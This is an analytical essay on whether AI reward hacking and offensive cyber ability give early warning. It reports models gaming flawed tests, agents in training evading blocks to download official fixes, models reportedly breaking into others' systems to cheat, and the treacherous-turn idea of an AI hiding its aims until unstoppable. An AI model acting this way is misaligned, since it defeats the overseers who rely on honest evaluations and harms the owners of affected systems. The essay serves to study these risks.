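Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models comes closest to isolating the effect of training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and pretraining. Their developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent, and the difference was large in all four kinds of task.

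This is strong evidence that later training can change the rate of cheating by a large factor without a larger base model. It doesn't prove that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, because the two models also differed in other parts of their later training.

#### Difficulty

All 13 models in Thaman's study cheated more on the hard tasks, including the two that had not cheated on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase was only 1.8 percentage points and could have been chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern across all the models. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. These results fit the switching model, in which an exploit becomes more attractive as honest work becomes less rewarding. A developer who tested only standard tasks could conclude that a model does not cheat, then see it start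 when customers gave it harder work.

In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more when the original task was easier. This is compatible with Thaman's result because difficulty affected different things in the two studies. Thaman made honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest success was impossible at every difficulty, but a harder task could make cheating harder because the agent still had to understand a complicated program.

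Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Cheating rose sharply when chains reached five steps, even though the models stayed the same. Step five was the first that the models couldn't check themselves, because the grader used hidden data. Such a sudden rise reflects the structure of the task and isn't evidence that the model crossed a capability threshold.

#### Instructions and tools

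Prompt wording can affect the cheating rate more than a generation of model progress does. Zhong and colleagues tried several prompts on their shorter problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. For o3, the strict prompt lowered the rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The effect was much weaker on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 percent.

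Explicit instructions not to cheat don't always reduce cheating. In 2025 METR results that MIRI reproduces, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt and in 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended. Asking it not to "reward hack" lowered the rate only to 70 percent.

Some models also cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them report a faulty task and stop. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

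Giving models more tools generally led to more cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. Thaman tightened the checks and restricted access to files, which cut the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. A newer model may therefore appear to cheat less just because its testers have fixed the environment.

#### Models that notice the test

Models can sometimes infer that they are taking a test. A model might then behave better, so that tests underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use. But noticing the test can also prompt cheating, which could bias results the other way. In one of Cursor's tasks, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the copy of the program on its computer was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the answer.

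A model can also learn to cheat only when a particular cue is present. Khalifa and Khan trained two small models with a sentence in the prompt that pointed to a loophole, and both came to exploit it nearly 100 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared, so testing either model without it would have shown almost no sign of what the model had learned.

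### The growth of cheating during training

Comparing checkpoints from one training run avoids many of these problems, because the model's design and the task usually stay the same. Several teams have made such comparisons and seen exploits appear or spread during training.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent to fix bugs in real software projects. Earlier agents had found the official fix by searching a project's history, so the Qwen team removed the links and labels that made this possible. Later in reinforcement learning, the agent found new routes to the fix by reconnecting the project to GitHub, the website that hosted the original code, or by downloading a fresh copy of the history.

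Agents need internet access to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on. They blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent why. They inspected the agent's work by hand and found that this had effectively eliminated the cheating.

Earlier agents had already looked for official fixes, which gave the team a general warning that a new agent might try again, but the team had not foreseen all the commands it would use. The agent may have tried these commands unsuccessfully before they began to work. The team's published curves plot test scores, so readers can't tell from them how such attempts built up. As the agent became more capable during the run with the blocker, its average number of turns per task also rose from 50 to 130, which gave it more chances to try something unusual.

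A second group saw similar behaviour. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that a coding agent in training searched the project history for the official fix and downloaded source code from GitHub. This makes it less likely that the Qwen result was peculiar to one model or training setup. The researchers responded by disabling the history commands and hiding the history folder.

#### Exploits found by chance

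Other experiments used planted loopholes to follow an exploit from its first appearance. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games". In one, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct, with only occasional audits. In another, a model learned to behave safely when a prompt was written in the style of a test and unsafely otherwise. In both games, models found the exploit by chance, received a reward for it, and used it more and more.

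This is an example of the discovery and reinforcement mechanism. Earlier checkpoints used the same exploit at a lower rate, so anyone who knew what to count could have watched its rate rise. In a third game, a model wrote summaries and was scored on how many words they shared with a reference text. The training rewarded cheating from the start, so the exploit could start without a lucky discovery.

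IBM Research also reports that once models had learned one exploit, they could use it in new tasks and find other exploits faster. A model's past exploits could therefore give some warning of new ones. But the models were also getting better at their intended tasks as they cheated more often, which made the cheating easier to miss.

A model's propensity to cheat can also grow without a new exploit. MIRI describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, told o3 what users, developers and the grader preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and increasingly so as training progressed. Researchers could use a measure like this to detect a gradual change before they knew which loophole the model would use.

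### A precursor of visible cheating

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such a change before cheating became common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with three loopholes in the tests. One let a program return an object that compared as equal to any correct answer. To check whether the model's programs really worked, they also ran a complete set of tests that the model never saw during training.

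At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked about three things:

1. Does the program solve the problem?
2. Will the flawed tests accept it?
3. If the tests would accept a wrong program, what makes this possible?

Two other AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers call the three abilities together PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title. They developed in this order:

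| Training step | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 27 | The model begins to tell right programs from wrong ones |
| 47 | It begins to predict what the flawed tests will accept |
| 103 | It begins to explain how to exploit them |
| 164 | At least 25 percent of its own programs cheat, and the rate stays there |

The first change is a poor warning by itself, because a student in any good programming course would also learn to recognise a wrong program. The third is a more specific warning, and it came about 60 steps before cheating became common.

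Beigi and colleagues then combined the three abilities into one score, the share of known exploits for which the model did well on all three questions. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained cheating began. That lead is about a quarter of the time from the start of training to sustained cheating. The researchers chose 0.35 to describe the pattern, but nearby values gave the same order of events.

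The score also helped predict later cheating in ways that the current rate of cheating did not. The researchers examined 200 checkpoints from before cheating became common. Among those that cheated less than 5 percent of the time, checkpoints with low scores were cheating 5 percent of the time 20 steps later, while those with high scores were cheating 37 percent of the time.

Warning signs also appeared in the model's own work. At step 40, it sometimes used the fake equality trick but reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick did not solve the problem and submitted it because the tests would accept it. However, what the model wrote while solving problems left out about a third of the exploit knowledge it revealed when questioned directly.

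#### Knowledge that remained after the cheating stopped

The researchers also copied the model at about step 180, when 40 percent of its programs cheated, and continued training the copy with rewards from the complete tests. Cheating fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests. Sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

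A model can therefore have a low rate of cheating even when it is readily able to cheat. While the complete tests were in use, a high score did not lead to cheating, so it would have been a false alarm if taken as a warning of visible cheating, but it would have correctly predicted that the model would cheat if a loophole reappeared.

When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to whichever one was left. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit heavily. This warning was shorter than the first, perhaps because a model that has already learned to look for weaknesses needs less practice to exploit another.

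The study provides some of the best evidence that cheating can build up before it becomes common. Its main limitation as a warning system is that the researchers already knew all three loopholes, and their questions included programs that used them. They also looked for signs of the three abilities inside the network, which appeared a few steps before the model's answers changed. But they found these signs using patterns identified at step 200, when the model had already learned to cheat.

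## Did the ability to exploit software jump in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into other organisations' systems, apparently to cheat on tests. Only a model that is good at attacking software could do this, and evaluators measured that skill in detail during 2026. Several of their tests record the steps a model completes as well as whether it reaches the goal, so they can show whether a sudden rise in successes looks gradual when models get partial credit.

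The evaluators told the models to attack simulated networks or software with known flaws. The results show what the models can do when told to attack, but not how often they would choose to use the same skill to game an objective.

### One attack scored in two ways

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

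The ability went from absent to present between two models when it was scored as pass or fail. The older model completed 50 percent of the steps and the newer one completed 69 percent, so scoring with partial credit shows a large improvement but not a new ability.

The longer record fits the metric argument even better. According to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's results from March 2026, the best model 18 months earlier completed fewer than 2 steps. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 under the same conditions and 15.6 with extended time. A count of finished attacks would have stayed at zero throughout those 18 months, while the step count rose about fivefold or more.

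The token limit also affects the results. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A model that needs 120 million tokens to finish scores zero, although it may be only slightly less efficient than one that passes.

The models differed less on short tasks than on the long attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results on its expert-level tasks, which test single skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, GPT-5.4 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6 percent. Only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack. A moderate advantage on each part of a task can become a large advantage on the whole task when every part has to work, as with long answers scored by exact match.

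### A few hard steps

The two averages can be used to check how far this explanation goes. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that a model completes each one with probability s, independently of the others, and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

s + s^2 + … + s^32 = s(1 − s^32) / (1 − s)

and the chance of finishing is s^32.

| Model | Average steps | Value of s that fits | Predicted share of runs finished | Runs finished |
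| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 22 percent | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 0.976 | 46 percent | 3 of 10 |

On these assumptions, the newer model fails half as often at each step and finishes about twice as often, without any ability appearing suddenly. But both models actually finished less often than the calculation predicts.

Ten runs are too few to conclude much from this gap alone. A model with a 22 percent chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9 percent of the time, and one with a 46 percent chance would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 25 percent of the time. Opus 4.6's best run, which LLM Wiki gives as 22 steps, is more informative. If all steps were equally hard, about a third of the runs should have gone further, and the chance that none of ten did would be about 2 percent.

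A few hard steps therefore probably matter most. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always completes the first 16 steps and only step 17 is hard. A model that never gets past step 17 averages 16 steps and never finishes. A model that gets past it three times in eight, and then completes the rest, averages 22 steps and finishes 38 percent of its runs. These figures are close to what AISI observed for the two models, but Opus 4.6 once reached step 22, so there must be more than one obstacle.

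In this example, partial credit makes a jump look smaller. The success rate on the step that matters goes from 0 to 38 percent, but the overall score rises only from 50 to 69 percent because it includes 16 steps that both models always complete. The score shows that a model has reached the obstacle but doesn't measure how close it is to overcoming it.

A model may also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the result gave little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

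AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance. Still, AISI points out that capability can improve notably without a new model release, so a test of one checkpoint may soon be out of date.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

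Other evaluators tested whether models could do something narrower: turn a known flaw in a program into a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results for two new tests. Anthropic had earlier run its own test on the Firefox browser.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, flaws taken to the top level | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
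| ExploitGym, successes with the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitGym, successes with any flaw | 36 of 898 | 226 of 898 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 181 |

The Firefox result has the largest ratio but is the weakest comparison, because Anthropic ran the two trials differently. The two ExploitGym results come from tests with the same instructions and two-hour limit.

#### ExploitGym

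ExploitGym is scored as pass or fail. A model passes only if it uses the intended flaw to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret as proof. Mythos Preview passed about ten times as often as Opus 4.6.

The underlying improvement could be much smaller than this jump. If an exploit requires several equally hard, independent steps, the formula for exact-match scoring also applies here. Raising the success rate from 1.7 to 17.5 percent then requires the loss per step to fall by a factor of only 2.3, however many steps there are. With ten steps, the success rate per step would rise from 66 to 84 percent.

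Opus 4.6 also showed an early, weak form of the ability, succeeding on 1.7 percent of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. A smaller test might have missed it. At that success rate, the model would fail every task in a 50-task test 43 percent of the time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that some of the tasks are probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can lead to a full exploit. If the true figure is 65 percent, Mythos Preview succeeded on 27 percent of the possible tasks and Opus 4.6 on 2.6 percent, which is the same ratio as on the full set of tasks.

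#### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) gives models partial credit for progress toward exploiting 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, it records which of 16 capabilities a model achieves. The capabilities are grouped into five tiers, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the V8 process. A program checks each capability and repeats the higher checks under varied conditions so that a lucky guess won't pass.

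Cheng and colleagues found that successive models moved up the ladder less steadily than they would have if progress were gradual. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the middle tier. The next tier required getting past one of the browser's main defences. Only Mythos Preview could do this reliably, and it did so for more than half of the flaws. Cheng and colleagues call this boundary a "capability cliff".

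No other model reached the top of the ladder in the standard setup. Each model had three attempts at each of the 41 flaws in two versions of the test, or 246 attempts in all. If every attempt had the same chance of success, zero successes would mean that the true rate was probably below 1.2 percent. One other model on the public leaderboard reached the top for 2 of the 41 flaws, but its score depended partly on a company's private software for running the model.

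Lee and Brumley also plot the probability that a model advances one more step from a given point. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of reaching the top, so a single step can control the result. Suppose a model completes three of four steps 90 percent of the time each, and the other 2 percent of the time. It reaches the top in 1.5 percent of its attempts. If only the weak step improves, from 2 to 70 percent, the model reaches the top in 51 percent of its attempts, which is about the share of flaws for which Mythos Preview succeeded.

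Partial credit therefore explained some, but not all, of the jump on ExploitBench. It showed that Opus 4.6 had begun to make progress before Mythos Preview arrived, which a count of complete exploits would have missed. But the ladder replaced one large jump with a few smaller ones at particular tiers. A finer ladder might break these up further, though someone would first have to identify the intermediate achievements.

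OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to a post by Alex Goryachev, compared with 78.5 percent for the OpenAI model before it. However, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Models may have learned from public discussions of the older flaws, so the perfect score probably overstates how well GPT-6 Astra handles new ones.

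### Did the rise beat the trend?

An ability can improve quickly without surprising anyone if it was already improving at that rate. To check whether Mythos Preview was better than the earlier trend predicted, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of cyber skills into one index. Leading models' scores on this index had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about as well as that line predicted for November. Its lead was about 7 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is a clear break from the trend, but the range is wide. A 3-month lead could be an unusually good release, while 13 months would be most of the period over which Epoch AI had measured the trend.

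Much of Mythos Preview's lead was on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks and a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money. Its lead was smaller on older tests because the best models had almost reached the maximum score. Some people had also compared GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable. Both comparisons made the released model look less exceptional than it was.

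A continuous metric can jump too, as the smart-contract test shows. It measures how much simulated money a model can steal from 12 contracts. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model, largely because it was the only model to succeed on all 12. Succeeding on another valuable contract adds millions of dollars at once, even if the model was already close to succeeding. The doubling time for the amount stolen fell from 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.7 months for later ones.

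#### Finding flaws

Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. A sudden gain in ability could explain the rise, but so could more searching, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for companies to search their software with Mythos Preview.

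The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that earlier models could already find most of the flaws in curl that Mythos Preview could, although curl is an unusually hard case. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at judging which flaws were real and serious, but that it was unclear whether it could find more flaws on the same budget.

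#### The length of tasks

AISI measured the trend differently, by the length of task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's short cyber tasks. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to make results comparable across models.

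In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate was fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to 8 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt, about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison exaggerates the break from the trend if Sonnet 4.5 was not the leading model of its time, and six tasks are a small sample.

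AISI could not measure how large the break was, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that the testers could not calculate a horizon.

The evidence for an unexpected jump is weaker for general software skills than for developing exploits. AISI estimates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months, and that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4 months.

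### The Zero Energy test

AISI responded to the April results by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results for three OpenAI models. The median times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

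| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the result went from complete failure to complete success in about two months.

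AISI lists several reasons for caution:

- It switched off the safeguards that limit help with cyberattacks in the public versions.
- The network had automated defences, but no people or AI systems watched for the attack and responded to it.
- The testers had turned off one of the standard Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the test shows less about breaking in from outside than about moving through a network once inside.
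- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had one narrow goal.

Because of these limits, the result doesn't apply directly to a well-defended company. They matter less for comparing models, unless the configuration error helped some models more than others. AISI also considers the result a minimum, since better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve it.

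The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

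This surprise is good evidence that people failed to predict the timing, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted it, because AISI had no earlier results on Zero Energy to extrapolate from.

### How close was GPT-5.6 Sol?

The failures alone don't show how close Sol came to succeeding. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Results from other tests also show that Sol clearly had some ability.

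Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of AI models, compared Sol with its successor in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks, single tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, single tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection, single tasks | 51% | 52% |

The pattern resembles AISI's results from April. The two models were close on single tasks, further apart on complete scenarios, and at opposite extremes on Zero Energy.

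But the improvement on Irregular's scenarios doesn't easily account for the change on Zero Energy. If success requires many equal and independent steps, going from 27 to 59 percent means the chance of failing each step fell by a factor of 2.5. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there was probably at least 76 percent. If Sol was 2.5 times as likely to fail each step, its success rate would be at least 51 percent. At that rate, even five failures in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time.

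The larger change has at least three possible explanations. One is that Zero Energy contains an obstacle that Sol could hardly ever overcome. AISI says that both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier networks. If success depended on this kind of research, partial credit for easier steps might have given little indication of when a model would be able to do such research.

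Another possibility is that Sol was making progress but too slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, though both succeeded every time. If Sol was slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would have needed about 118 hours. With any shorter time limit, a steady gain in speed would have appeared in the results as a switch from failure to success.

The third is that Irregular's figures are averages over scenarios of different difficulty, which can smooth out sudden changes, while Zero Energy is one network. Twelve runs on that network show that a model can solve it reliably, but another network might have produced a mixture of successes and failures.

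Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra also shows how much results depend on the choice of problem. Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model could take over a network built to be hard to attack. The two groups may not have meant the same thing by "hardened", and AISI's configuration error made its network easier to attack. Still, readers of Irregular's assessment would probably not have expected AISI to record 11 successes out of 11.

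## What does each side imply about warning?

AISI expected its hardest simulated network to withstand attack for much longer than it did. Surprises like this are relevant to an older debate about whether weaker AI systems will give warning of what stronger ones do. One side argues that progress is gradual, so people will see trouble coming. The other argues that abilities appear at thresholds, so good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a stronger one will behave. Both conclusions need more support than a claim about whether progress is gradual or sudden.

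### The case for expecting warning

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so the world would already be changing very fast before the most powerful systems arrived.

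Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), who co-founded MIRI, answered the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano. Christiano expects gradual change mainly for economic reasons. If it is worth spending some sum to train a system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on a slightly worse one. Where many well-funded companies compete, they have also already made the easy improvements, so few large jumps remain. Christiano allowed for bigger jumps in neglected fields, where a large laboratory may take over from a single programmer. Christiano told Yudkowsky that whatever the most dangerous system does, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing".

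Schaeffer reached a similar conclusion from the work on metrics. In a 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer accepted that artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) could have huge consequences, but said that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

Christiano was mainly discussing AI's effect on the world and Schaeffer was discussing general intelligence, so neither claim is directly about exploits. Getting from them to a warning about new ways of gaming an objective takes four claims:

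1. Capability grows continuously.
2. Serious exploits have weaker forerunners in earlier systems.
3. Developers notice these forerunners and understand them.
4. The developers' fixes still work on stronger systems, or enough time remains to find better ones.

A commenter on *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, a later review of the debate, comes close to defending the whole chain. The commenter expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers learn from each generation of models and can add whatever is missing to the training data or to the written specification of how a model should behave. They concede that this could fail if AI systems begin to improve themselves, especially without people involved.

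### The case against relying on it

In *Context disaster*, on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws can support a statistical guarantee about later draws from the same barrel, but not from a different one. A stronger system is like a different barrel because it can choose from more options.

The notation for the proxy objective P and the true objective T makes this precise. Set T to zero for the outcome if nobody runs the system. Let π₁ be the policy with the highest proxy score among those a weak system can find, and π₂ the one with the highest score among the larger set that a strong system can find. Things go wrong if

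T(π₁) > 0 > T(π₂)

The objective hasn't changed, and both systems maximise it faithfully. Testing π₁ more thoroughly would only confirm that π₁ is good.

Yudkowsky explains in *Edge instantiation* why the best policy in a larger set might be bad. The maximum of an imperfect objective tends to lie at an extreme that its designers would find bizarre. Suppose they want an agent to fill a cauldron and reward it for the amount of water touching the inside. The agent floods the building. They forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to carry the water. They then give full reward for four buckets and nothing extra for more. If a simple plan has a 99.9 percent chance of filling the cauldron and a plan with many machines has a 99.99 percent chance, the agent still chooses the plan with many machines.

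Yudkowsky uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for the option a system moves to after each repair. A weak system might show no such failures, or only a harmless version that developers could easily fix. Developers who relied on experiments could then believe they had solved the problem.

A system might also recognise that its goals differ from its developers' and deliberately do what they want until they can no longer stop it. Arbital calls this a treacherous turn.

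In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes highly capable far outside its training but its trained good behaviour does not carry over. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it did so partly by giving them a desire for sex. Once people could reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Soares thinks many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills of accurate belief and effective planning, but nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers intended.

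Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the 2022 experiments with flawed objectives, holds a position between the two sides. In the series *More Is Different for AI*, he argues that machine learning systems have often changed in kind as they grew and will do so again. But in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, he argues that people can predict some of these changes.

Applied to exploits, the case against expecting warning comes to this:

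- Below some threshold an exploit does not pay, so good behaviour there is weak evidence about behaviour above it.
- Nobody tests for a strategy that nobody has thought of.
- Removing one exploit leaves the next best one.

### How continuous is progress?

Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the relevant human brain machinery but far less than 10 percent of humans' effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, and that a quantity tends to improve more steadily when people work on it directly. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities. The human case is evidence that such jumps are possible, but a single case under very different conditions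 is weak evidence of how likely they are in AI.

The measurements of language models are more informative. Broad averages, such as pretraining loss and Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, have mostly improved steadily. Narrow skills have sometimes jumped, as when the Pythia models learned to copy a sequence, or when Mythos Preview became the first model that could reliably get past one of Chrome's main defences. These jumps do not refute Christiano's claim, which is about the overall usefulness of the most advanced models. But an exploit may depend on a single narrow skill, and steady improvement is least certain for narrow skills.

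How large a jump must be to count also matters. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare across technologies and is not convinced by the arguments that AI will be an exception, though it treats the question as open. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, which is small on a scale of years. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so a jump that is small by historical standards can still leave testers no time to prepare.

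### Do serious exploits have forerunners?

Yudkowsky accepts that people can always find a forerunner if they look hard enough, but he objects that a system with most of the technology may have hardly any of the effect. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did.

Let k be the average number of neutrons in one generation of the reaction for each neutron in the generation before. Starting from a million neutrons, the number after 10,000 generations is

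1,000,000 × k^10,000

This is about 45 if k is 0.999, but about 22 billion if k is 1.001. A 0.2 percent change in k separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows rapidly.

The same example also supports the gradualists. Below the threshold, each neutron added from outside leads to a total of 1 / (1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Someone who understands the physics can plot the reciprocal of this total as they add fuel, see it fall towards zero, and estimate when the reaction will sustain itself, so they get good warning even though the output jumps.

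For AI, Yudkowsky's main example is concealment. A system that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators will not act, because they would catch it, but a system that is certain of hiding everything might. If getting caught is 1,000 times as bad for a system as success is good, acting is worthwhile only when its chance of escaping notice is above 99.9 percent. This is the switching model with a very high threshold, so an earlier system with nearly all the skill of the dangerous one shows no unusual behaviour.

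So far, the evidence from language models mostly favours the gradualists. GPT-4o occasionally took shortcuts before o1 and o3 took them more often. Wu and Tang's small models rewrote their tests unsuccessfully before they learned to do it for a reward. The Qwen team's earlier agents looked up official fixes before a later one found new routes to them. The clearest exceptions come from simulations, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek and the blocked ramp.

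Hindsight weakens this record, because people usually identify a forerunner after they know the exploit, when it is easy to find something earlier that resembles it. The record is also weaker because the forerunners gave more warning of a general kind of behaviour than of a specific method, since o1 and o3 mostly took different shortcuts from GPT-4o's.

### What does good behaviour in a weaker system show?

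John Danaher, who writes about the philosophy of technology, set out the case for testing under the name "the safety test objection". According to this objection, if developers rigorously test an AI in a restricted environment before they release it, that should ensure it is safe.

Arbital answers with an example. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would also let the stranger steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you test the stranger by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. Both an altruist and a con man who wanted the ten billion would hand them over. The result is equally probable on either hypothesis (a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1), so it should not change your opinion of the stranger.

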